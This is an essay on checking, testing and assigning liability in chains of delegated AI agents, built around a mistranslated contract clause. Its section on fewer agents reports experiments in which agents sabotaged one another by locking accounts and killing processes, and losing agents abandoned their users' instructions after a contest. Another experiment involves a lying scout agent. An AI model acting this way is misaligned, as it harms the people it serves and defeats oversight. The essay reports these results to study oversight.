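Tomašev and colleagues want people to confirm any step that is irreversible or has serious consequences. If a translation fails a check, the orchestrator can give it to another agent, but if something goes wrong with a payment or a signature, the system should stop or ask a person. They also propose "liability firebreaks" in long delegation chains, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user to renew its authority.

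In the contract example, the head of purchasing already decides whether to take the irreversible step of signing. Her approval doesn't prevent the mistake because she sees only a memo with the figure €100,000. To be useful, the request for approval would have to show what the figure depends on and which of those things nobody has verified.

Asking her more often won't necessarily help, because people who get constant alarms, many of them false, stop paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest letting routine work through and requiring a justification or manual step when uncertainty is high. But if the translator writes "net of discounts" without flagging any uncertainty, the system may treat the tax calculation as routine.

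The people who approve work also need to stay competent. If agents read all the firm's contracts, its staff will gradually lose the ability to judge whether a memo makes sense. The proposed remedy is to give people some tasks that agents could have done, to keep them in practice. This would take some time, and it only preserves skills the staff already have, so it wouldn't teach them to read Portuguese.

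### When one agent vouches for another

Suppose the orchestrator, A, gives the contract to a contract-review agent, B, which gets the translation from a third agent, C. A may have no access to C, particularly if B belongs to a company that doesn't want its customers to know who its suppliers are. Under the framework, B checks C's work and writes a short report, which in the paper's example gives a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. B signs the report cryptographically and sends it to A with its own results. A then checks B's work directly and confirms that B has signed the report on C's work.

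A's task has changed from judging C to judging how well B judges C. As with a signed agent card, the signature proves who wrote the report, but not that the translation deserves its score of 0.87. B may not be able to tell whether it does, because B went to C for its better Portuguese. B can check that every clause is there, that the numbers match and that the English makes sense, but "net of discounts" would pass all of these checks.

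B is better placed to check work that it delegates to save time. If it gives ten annexes to ten copies of itself, it could have done any of them, so it should recognise good work, though it may miss mistakes that it would have made too. Signed reports are therefore probably more informative about work that an agent delegated for speed than about work it delegated for expertise.

A small calculation shows how much depends on B. Suppose C is right 85% of the time, and B catches 60% of its errors and never rejects a correct translation. Of the translations that B signs, the share that are right is

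0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.40) ≈ 93%.

If B catches no errors, the share stays at 85%. The signature looks the same in both cases.

Tomašev and colleagues would have a trusted third party certify B's checking. As with certificates of skill, A would have to trust the certifier, and a certificate for checking contracts in general would be weak evidence that B can check Portuguese ones. A more direct test is to plant errors in some translations and count how many B reports. If B finds 12 out of 20, its true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%. Someone who knows Portuguese has to write the errors, but the firm could reuse them after each change to the system.

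A can also look for contradictions, even if it doesn't know the subject. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. Because the reports overlapped, a false one would eventually conflict with a true one. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

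So A could have a second translator read the fee clause and compare the two versions. A disagreement would show that something needs attention, though not which version is right. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks if both translators run on the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on one model started at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the project's code.

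### Testing before anyone relies on it

All of this checking happens while the system does real work. Reid and colleagues propose testing a team of agents in four stages, with gradually higher stakes, to find out how it fails before it can do much harm.

| Stage | What it involves | For the contract system |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simplified scenarios | Invented contracts with deliberately ambiguous terms |
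| Sandbox | Realistic conditions, cut off from the outside world | Old contracts whose true cost the firm knows |
| Pilot | Limited real use with extra human supervision | Real contracts that a lawyer also reads |
| Full use | Monitoring for known and new failures | Regular spot checks, and comparison with the bills |

They recommend running whole simulations because testing each agent with single prompts isn't enough. An agent's behavior depends on the messages it has already received, so a team may behave differently after several rounds. The same simulation can also turn out differently each time, so testers need to repeat it. They should test the agents exactly as the firm will use them, since a changed prompt or an added tool effectively makes a different agent. If two stages give conflicting results, the firm should find out why before going further.

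A simulation will usually leave out some of the difficulties of real work. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor:

expected failure rate = p × n.

If the system misreads 2% of simulated fee clauses and the firm chooses a safety factor of 3, it should plan for an error rate of 6%. The choice of factor is a judgement, with larger values for less realistic simulations. The formula doesn't work when the simulation produces no failures, because it then gives an estimate of zero. After 50 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 6%, and with the same safety factor the firm should plan for about 17%. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by creating difficult conditions, such as contradictory instructions or a malfunctioning agent.

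People supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the finished system, which can hide problems between the agents. If a lawyer quietly corrects *valor líquido* in every memo, the pilot will look like a success, and the errors will appear only after the lawyer has left. The firm should score each memo before the lawyer changes it.

This guidance assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. The head of purchasing can test the system she buys on old contracts, but only its seller can vary the specialists' prompts or replace a specialist with a faulty agent. Her results may also become outdated without her knowing, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

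### Would fewer agents be easier to check?

Reid and colleagues also advise comparing any team of agents with a single agent that does the same work. If the single agent does as well, the firm can avoid the handovers and everything needed to check them.

Anthropic has started to recommend using fewer subagents in some cases. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) explains when to do this and how to move the subagents' work into the main agent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German summary by Cornelißen (2026), describes the alternative as one agent that loads tools and "skills" (written instructions for particular kinds of work) only when it needs them. In Anthropic's projects with customers, this often worked better than either a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and it was usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured roughly double the speed. This evidence is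 fairly weak because the customers are anonymous, but Anthropic sells tools for building teams of agents and charges by the token, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the case for using fewer subagents.

According to Cornelißen, large organisations often give each department its own subagent, so that the system resembles the company's organisation chart. Every handover is a summary and loses detail. Teams build overlapping subagents and add their own rules to the main prompt until the rules contradict one another. Each team tests its own part, and nobody measures the final result. This last problem is especially bad for an overseer, because the translation team and the tax team could both report excellent scores while the memos remain wrong.

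Contradictory instructions can also lead agents to work against each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging one another, for instance by locking accounts and killing each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In several of those, though, the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to follow by holding a performance contest, and the losers dropped their own users' instructions.

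Teams do worst when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most proposed code changes never became part of the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem by rarely touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Making one agent a "CEO" that assigned work to the others made little difference.

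As in HiddenBench, one agent with all the facts can decide better than several that each have some. Anthropic gave similar hidden-profile tasks to groups of four agents and to single agents with all the facts. The single agents chose the best option nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%.

Finally, delegation uses more computing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents in the company's tests typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work. The extra tokens are used for copying context to each agent, coordinating the work and summarising results for the next agent.

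#### When subagents are worth it

Anthropic still recommends subagents for some jobs. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an agent that does everything itself keeps every file it has read in its context, which makes it slower and more expensive. Keeping side tasks out of the main context is one use of subagents that Anthropic consistently found beneficial. Four hundred contracts probably won't fit in one context, though a single forty-page contract may fit comfortably.

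Work that divides into independent pieces also suits a team. Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws with Mythos Preview. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266 using 27 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The separate agents found nine flaws that the group missed. These agents didn't need each other's results, and if one missed a flaw, the others could carry on unaffected.

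A team of models can cost less than a single strong model if cheaper models do most of the work. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that when Claude Fable 5 planned the work and the smaller Sonnet 5 did it, the pair achieved 96% of Fable 5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, at 46% of the cost. In a programming test, Sonnet 5 did the work and asked Fable 5 for advice about once per task, which gave 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost. These figures come from Anthropic and include the cost of running the models, but not the time people spend checking the results. The saving on BrowseComp may be smaller than it looks if the errors behind the 4% shortfall are hard to find.

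Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises starting with the simplest arrangement that could work, and observes that some teams choose an arrangement because it sounds sophisticated. The right arrangement can also change, because the software around a model reflects assumptions about what the model can't do, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that those assumptions become outdated as models improve. A firm that separated translation from tax work because an older model couldn't handle both should occasionally test whether a newer one can.

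One capable agent could read the supplier's Portuguese contract, extract the fee clause and calculate the tax, with access to the original wording at every step. The overseer would then read one trace instead of interpreting signed reports. But a single agent can misread *valor líquido* as easily as a team can, and nobody else would be reading the clause. A second agent is therefore most useful as an independent reader that gets the Portuguese clause and the question but not the first agent's answer, and that preferably runs on another company's model. If the two disagree, the head of purchasing can send a lawyer just that clause instead of the whole forty-page contract.

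## Who is accountable for delegated work?

Suppose the head of purchasing has the complete trace, and a hundred reruns show that the €117,647 bill came as a surprise mainly because the translator wrote "net of discounts". She still doesn't know who is to blame, who should pay, or who has to prevent it from happening again.

People use the word "responsible" for four different things. Causing a failure means doing something without which it wouldn't have happened, as a translation model does when its mistake leads to the failure. Blame requires someone who should have acted differently and could reasonably have known it, such as a developer who saw the same mistake in testing and ignored it. Owing compensation is a legal duty to pay for a loss, and it doesn't always require blame. An employer, for example, usually pays for damage its employees do at work, however carefully it chose them. Someone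 may also have to explain what happened and put it right, even if they neither caused the error nor pay for it, such as a new head of purchasing who inherits a contract affected by it.

A model can cause a failure and write an explanation of it, but it can't pay for the damage or change how a firm approves contracts. An accountability gap is a harm or error that no person or organisation can be made to answer for, even though people set the system up. A gap can exist in one sense of accountability but not in another. For example, if nobody could have foreseen an error, perhaps nobody is to blame, but an insurer may still pay.

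### Why delegation might leave a gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Five companies contributed to the contract memo, and each can blame another. The tax provider's model calculated correctly from the clause it received. The translation provider never promised to explain ambiguous terms. The orchestrator's maker sells a general tool, and the firm relied on what it had bought.

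Agents that rarely object may make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. A model will generally comply unless a request breaks one of its rules, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain without any agent questioning it.

Thompson proposed judging each official by what that person contributed and could have known. He rejected the views that the person at the top answers for everything and that only the group as a whole is responsible. Blame also doesn't shrink as more people share it. If a manager at the orchestrator's maker knew that specialists drop ambiguities, and the head of purchasing knew that nobody had checked the translation, both can be fully to blame.

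This reply is weaker when nobody was assigned the missing precaution, such as settling what *valor líquido* meant. In a government department, one could then blame whoever divided up the work. Here an orchestrator divided it without any person's approval.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a different reason to expect a responsibility gap. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its training and experience rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, so its makers and users can't fully predict it. He concluded that there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible.

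However, people can often predict how frequently a machine will fail even if they can't predict a particular failure. If tests show that a translator misreads two fee clauses in every hundred, a firm that gives it 500 contracts should expect about ten misreadings. The firm controls whether it takes that risk. Matthias's argument is stronger where nobody has a usable error rate, such as when the work is new or the provider has replaced the model without saying so. Even then, somebody chose to use an untested system, and a provider that replaced the model knew about the change and withheld it.

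The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which the blame fell on a person who had little control. She calls this a moral crumple zone (2019). The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that it had received the command to close. Much of the early blame went to the operators.

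The head of purchasing relied on a memo, much as those operators relied on a light. *When Agent Accountability Lands on Managers* (2026) points out that a manager who gives the final approval may not have built the system or chosen its vendor, but an employer or a court may still treat that approval as the point where a human exercised judgement. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a delegation chain merely to absorb liability.

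Elish's cases show that this happens, though a few famous accidents can't show how often. Sometimes the nearest person did have control. If the head of purchasing had the budget for half an hour with a Brazilian lawyer and knew that nobody had checked the translation, it is fair to blame her in part. It would be much less fair if her employer had banned outside lawyers and allowed her ten minutes per contract.

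### Should whoever deploys the system answer for all of it?

A simple way to close the accountability gap is to hold whoever deploys the system accountable for everything it does. The deployer chose to delegate, gains from it, and can test the system or buy insurance. Anyone the system harms then has one party to pursue and doesn't need to understand the delegation chain.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that a chatbot on its website gave a passenger about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

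The rule that the deployer answers for everything works well when a system harms an outsider. In the contract example, however, the firm is both the deployer and the party that lost money, so the rule would leave the loss with the firm. That may be acceptable for a large manufacturer, but it gives the translation provider no reason to improve the translator, and the firm can't retrain it. The rule therefore seems more useful for deciding whom an injured outsider should approach first. The deployer could then recover some of the money from the companies that could have prevented the error.

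### Who owes whom for the licence?

The firm has to pay the supplier because it signed the contract, and its own adviser's misreading usually doesn't release it. What the firm might recover from the other companies depends on national law and on the contracts between them, but some principles are common.

The firm would first have to show what it lost, which may not be the €17,647. Courts commonly compare the firm's position with the one it would have been in if it had received correct advice. If it would have bought similar software elsewhere for €105,000 in total, it has lost €12,647. If it would have signed anyway, it may have no loss it can claim.

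The law of agency uses the terms "agent" and "sub-agent" differently from the field of AI. A legal agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal. An AI system can't be a legal agent because it has no legal personality. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. A legal sub-agent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The agent needs the principal's permission to appoint a sub-agent and is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

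These positions belong to the companies, not their models. The orchestrator's maker probably isn't the firm's legal agent either, since it sells a service and has no authority to sign for the firm. But a main contractor generally answers for its subcontractors in a similar way. Tomašev and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI delegation, in which the customer claims from the company it hired and that company claims from its own supplier.

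| Party | Its part in the error | What the firm could claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Signed without a second reading | Nothing from itself | This may reduce what it gets from others |
| Orchestrator's maker | Its system withheld the Portuguese clause from the tax specialist and didn't check the memo | Breach of contract | The terms of service, and proof of carelessness |
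| Translation provider | Its model misread *valor líquido* | Negligence | No contract with the firm, and a purely financial loss |
| Clause-extraction provider | Its model worked from the translation | Probably nothing | Its model made no error of its own |
| Tax provider | Its model worked from the translation | Probably nothing | Its model made no error of its own |

The claim against the orchestrator's maker is the most promising, but a company that provides a service often owes only reasonable care, not a correct result. If the best available systems misread 2% of fee clauses, a maker whose system does the same may not have broken any duty, in which case the firm would get nothing even if everyone agreed on what happened.

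Contracts can also limit what each company pays. Suppose the firm proves a loss of €12,647, but the maker's terms cap its liability at one year's subscription, €2,400, and the translation provider's contract with the maker caps the provider's liability at €200. If both caps hold, the firm bears €10,247, the maker bears €2,200, and the translation provider, whose model made the mistake, bears €200, less than 2% of the loss.

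### European rules on supply chains and defective products

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Checking a supplier's contract isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article doesn't help the firm here.

If the firm used the same orchestrator to shortlist applicants, it could become a provider without building anything. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system for a high-risk use. Under Article 25, the orchestrator's maker would then have to give the firm the necessary information, unless the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The firm would also need written agreements with its component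 suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply.

Most of these duties will start later than planned. An amending regulation, 2026/1744, moved the date for most listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to Mills. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and doesn't itself give someone who loses money a claim for compensation.

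The EU's new Product Liability Directive does create such claims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

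The firm still gets nothing, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Purely financial loss isn't covered. Banks are also leaving such losses with customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

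The directive would help much more if a delegated task caused an injury. For example, an orchestrator that controls an insulin pump might get the dose from another company's specialist model. If a wrong dose injures the patient, she can claim full compensation from the company that made the complete system, provided it authorised or consented to the specialist's use. She can also claim from the specialist's maker if its model was defective. She has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but she doesn't have to identify the agent at fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can ease her burden of proof if the technical difficulties are excessive. The company that pays her can then seek money from the others, and at that stage it matters which agent failed.

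This largely answers Matthias, because compensation no longer depends on whether anyone foresaw the error. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a manufacturer that still controls its software can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update.

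Open markets for agents may create a new gap in accountability. The European Parliament and Council explain in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If the pump's orchestrator finds an unfamiliar specialist through its agent card and uses it in the middle of a task, it is unclear whether the manufacturer has authorised that. A court could find that it has, since the manufacturer built a system whose purpose is to find and use specialists. It could also find that it hasn't, by comparing the system to a phone that lets its owner install any app. The preamble also states that information is not a product, so if the system only displayed the dose and the patient injected it herself, the parties might argue over whether the wrong number was defective software or just information.

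Many countries are also late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, an undated survey that includes events from July 2026, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished and twelve other states as having drafts. Januschewsky reports that Austria had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Without a national law, claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

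The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Parliament were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

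In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can reach, to make people meaningfully accountable by setting points at which someone must approve, to build in technical controls, and to inform and train users. Limits on access and required approvals would help in the contract example. But the framework gives the firm no claim to compensation, and required approvals do little if the person approving is inattentive.

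### When the AI is a colleague

That attention may depend on what the organisation calls its AI. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

The researchers then gave managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review them. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same regardless of the stated author. The analysis included 813 managers.

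Overall, the description made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes, but it did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
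| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The F1 score rises when managers find real errors and falls when they raise false alarms. Accuracy did not fall comparably when managers thought a human employee had written the documents, so the effect doesn't seem to come from supervising "employees" in general. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, because managers assign responsibility to a system that nobody can discipline or sue. One manager told them that after an error "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that another manager had an agent called Kevin at work, and that people there would say Kevin had made a mistake when something went wrong.

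The evidence is weaker than some summaries suggest. If the same 23% applies to those who finished, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each description. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil (2026) notes that this wasn't the main subgroup comparison the researchers registered in advance, and that some estimates are noisy. Organisations that put agents on charts may also differ from others in ways that explain the result, although the researchers found no similar pattern by industry, company size or managers' own use of AI.

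The headline number also varies. The March 2026 draft reports a 16% fall in the F1 score. Heil, using a later version, reports 17% fewer errors detected. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes an article by the consulting firm's researchers, gives 18% and doesn't mention that the effect was limited to a subgroup.

The extra requests for review aren't necessarily bad. The experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had found fewer than half of the errors, and in a real firm a second reader might catch what the first missed. Heil points out that the researchers didn't observe any later review, so the final documents could have been better or worse. But if the second reader also assumes the work belongs to someone else, two reviews could add little.

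This study's findings and Elish's can both apply to the same case. The study measured what managers felt before anything went wrong, when they took less responsibility for themselves and gave more to the machine, while Elish studied whom others blamed afterwards. The head of purchasing might check the memo less carefully because an "AI colleague" wrote it, and then find that her employer holds only her accountable for signing it.

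### Agents that must accept liability or stop

Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept liability for the rest of the chain or stop and ask the user. If it accepts, it in effect insures the user, who never has to pursue the companies below it, even if one of them has gone bankrupt.

Insurance has a price. If 2% of contract memos contain an error that costs the customer €12,647 on average, the expected loss is

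0.02 × €12,647 ≈ €253

per memo. A maker that accepts liability would have to charge at least that much on top of its other costs. This gives it a strong reason to improve, because halving the error rate would save it about €126 on every memo. But most customers are used to paying far less, and some would choose the uninsured version. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, and want a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

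An agent also can't accept liability itself because it owns nothing, so a company or an insurer has to accept it instead. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task should deposit money and forfeit it if the work proves bad, with human experts or AI agents settling disputes. The customer would have to object within a fixed period. If an error is found after that, the framework lowers the agent's reputation but doesn't provide for payment. This would probably apply to a tax error found three years later.

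The option to stop also has a weakness. If the head of purchasing lets the orchestrator continue, she takes on the risk, though she is no better able to judge the translation than before. Unless she has a realistic alternative, such as sending the clause to a lawyer, the firebreak could create a crumple zone, in which she is blamed for an error she had little chance of catching.

### Tracing an action to a person

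In a chain of agents from several companies, it may be unclear who authorised an action. A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement that a particular agent may do particular things for a particular person until a set time. For example, the head of purchasing could sign a credential that lets the orchestrator read one contract and spend up to €50 by Friday. Any service the orchestrator contacts could check her signature and refuse a request that exceeds the limits.

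*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines such credentials with three other ways of identifying an agent: a fingerprint of the model, an ongoing check that the agent's behaviour still fits that model, and a cryptographic identity for each agent. The behavioural check is meant to catch a provider or an attacker who swaps the model while keeping the name, which an ordinary signature wouldn't reveal. The delegation credentials are meant to stop an owner from denying responsibility for what an agent did.

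A credential can prove that the head of purchasing authorised the work, but not that she understood the risk or that she should pay when another company's model fails. It may make her easier to blame, because her name is at the top of every chain while the people who chose the translator remain anonymous. A fairer record would also name whoever selected each specialist and whoever approved each change of model. Credentials also won't reveal mistakes made within the rules, such as a wrong translation by a model that had permission to translate.

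### A named owner

Wiles and colleagues, quoted by Heil, advise firms to "pair each agent with an explicitly accountable human owner". They also recommend minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work and clear rules on who remains responsible when people pass it on. Having an accountable owner at least gives the firm someone to ask, though that person doesn't have to be to blame or pay for the loss.

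With an orchestrator, somebody has to own the whole system as well as each agent, including the way the system divides work and combines results. Otherwise, the translator's owner could show that it translates well on average, and the tax specialist's owner could show that it calculated correctly, but neither would have to notice that the tax specialist never saw the Portuguese clause. Heil would also add an owner for each source the agents rely on, and a date when someone last confirmed that source. In the contract system, those sources would include the database of withholding rates.

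Naming an owner for the system does little if that person has no power. The owner needs access to the traces, time to read some of them, money for tests and outside experts, and authority to switch the system off even when a department is waiting for its memo. Without these, the firm has only chosen in advance who will take the blame for failures that person couldn't prevent. The owner inside the firm also can't inspect or change the specialist models, so the orchestrator's maker needs its own owner whom the firm can contact. When either owner changes jobs, someone has to take over this duty along with the rest of the job.
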